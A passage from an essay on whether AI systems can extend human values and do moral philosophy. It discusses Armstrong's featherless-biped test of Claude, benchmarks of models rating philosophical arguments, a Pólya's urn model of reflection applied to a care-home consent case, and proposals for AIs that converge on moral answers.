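Armstrong thinks people extend values by noticing that a situation is unusual in a way that matters, picking out the relevant concepts, and then weighing them. He says language models are good at the weighing but can't reliably do the first two steps. His evidence includes a test based on an old story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable about a scientist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener seizes "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't really human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude mentioned Diogenes and his chicken, but it replied that the fellow was human and didn't consider that he might be a chicken.

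Armstrong admitted that his wording was misleading, and many human readers would probably make the same mistake. One critic pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong agreed that better descriptions could solve this particular problem, but expected new problems to keep appearing, as they have for self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight. These cars now carry paying passengers without a driver in several cities but still make mistakes in unusual situations, which gives both sides some support. A second critic agreed that language models generalise worse than people but thought the gap was smaller than many believe.

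Armstrong concedes that both camps can read the evidence as confirming their view. In the second post, he also says that treating all these problems as failures of one ability is a judgement call. Even if he is wrong about that, the early stages of his research plan would help the care home, because an AI that noticed what was unusual about this resident could explain it to the nurses and ask a better question. In the last stage, the AI would extend values with less and less human input, and Armstrong hopes to test whether it does so at least as well as any human would. People disagree about which extension is the good one in this resident's case, so the test would need a standard that nobody has yet agreed on.

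### Marking an AI's philosophy

When a question has no agreed answer, one way to test an AI is to grade its judgement of arguments instead of its conclusions. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short philosophical and political texts and rated each by hand for qualities such as strength and correctness. One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie has this duty.

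One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave it almost no credit, since the premise is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1. The raters preferred a critique of the second premise, because anyone who says all her beliefs are true has already endorsed her moral ones.

Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models ranked two critiques in the wrong order, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, perhaps because companies train them to reason this way mainly on mathematics and coding. The models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. A single researcher's ratings determined the correct order, so the error partly measures how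 far the models share her taste in arguments.

Philosophers may already prefer an AI's answers when they don't know who wrote them. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, asked 16 philosophy students and scholars to rate unlabelled answers by AI models and by philosophers with doctorates. In 2023, the AI averaged 2.85 out of 5 and the philosophers 3.45. By 2025, the AI averaged 4.35 and the philosophers 3.91, and the AI scored slightly higher even for originality. In interviews that year, the participants still denied that AI could really philosophise. One complained that it always works within a question's framework and never challenges it, which is close to Armstrong's complaint. The study was small, with only 12 raters left by the third year.

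Other tests examine narrower skills. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses 220 American judicial opinions to test whether models can recognise a judge's philosophy of law and apply it. A model could learn to reason perfectly like Hart or like Dworkin and still not help anyone choose between them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests whether models can defend their reasoning about dilemmas under questioning. It does not penalise them for changing their position, since a good question can be a reason to do so.

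The first *AI Philosophy Competition*, for essays produced mainly by AI, closed to entries on 31 October 2026. A panel that includes the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves is judging the essays, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. An AI could write an excellent essay on consent and dementia, but that might not settle the question, because Dworkin and Dresser both made good cases and came to opposite conclusions.

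### Settling without finding anything

Pólya's urn, a simple mathematical model, shows how reflection could reach a stable view when there is nothing to discover. An urn holds one white ball, for the resident's present wishes, and one black ball, for her refusal. Each day a nurse draws a ball at random and thinks about that consideration. She then returns the ball with another of the same colour. The added ball represents how people more easily recall what they have thought about recently.

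chance of drawing white = white balls / all balls

After ten days, every number of white draws from 0 to 10 is equally likely. After a thousand days, one more draw hardly changes the proportion, so the nurse has a settled view. But that view was equally likely to end up anywhere between complete support for the present wishes and complete support for the refusal. If she started again from the same two balls, she would probably settle somewhere else.

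Real reflection is less blind than this, since people can notice bad arguments. But where two good arguments conflict, the one a nurse accepts first may become her standard for judging the other. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that, on a larger scale, different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He also acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

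It can also matter whether the AI looks for agreement before or after extrapolating people's views. In an online discussion of *CEV*, a post about Yudkowsky's proposal, readers argued that agreement becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates, and that it might be better to find what people agree on first. The care home's staff all agree today that nobody should force tablets on a resident who spits them out. If the AI extrapolated each person's views separately, one of them might decide that force is sometimes kind, and the staff would no longer all agree.

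Designers could fix the order of the nurse's reading in advance, so that the AI couldn't steer the reflection towards an easy answer. But the nurse might side with the resident's earlier refusal after reading Dworkin first, and with the resident's present wishes after reading Dresser first. Whoever wrote the reading list would then have decided the resident's treatment. The AI could instead simulate every order, but if half of them led to each conclusion, it could predict the nurse's reflections accurately and still have no answer about consent.

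The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), they give about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. In one plan, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several AIs that reason in different ways, see which methods do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those methods on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if very different approaches reached the same conclusion, that would be evidence that the conclusion was true.

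A realist about consent can make the same argument about the nurses. If ten of them reflected separately and each was equally likely to reach either answer, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 500. If they did all agree, the cause would probably be something other than luck. It could be a fact about consent, but it could also be their shared training. AIs that learned from much the same human writing might agree for a similar reason. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of such a fact when the people or AIs have less in common.

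Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the AIs may never converge, because an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well. They might also do equally well on checkable questions, since two excellent forecasters can agree about the resident's chances of recovery but disagree about how much her signature should count. A realist could still say that one of them is wrong, but the AI would have no way to tell which.
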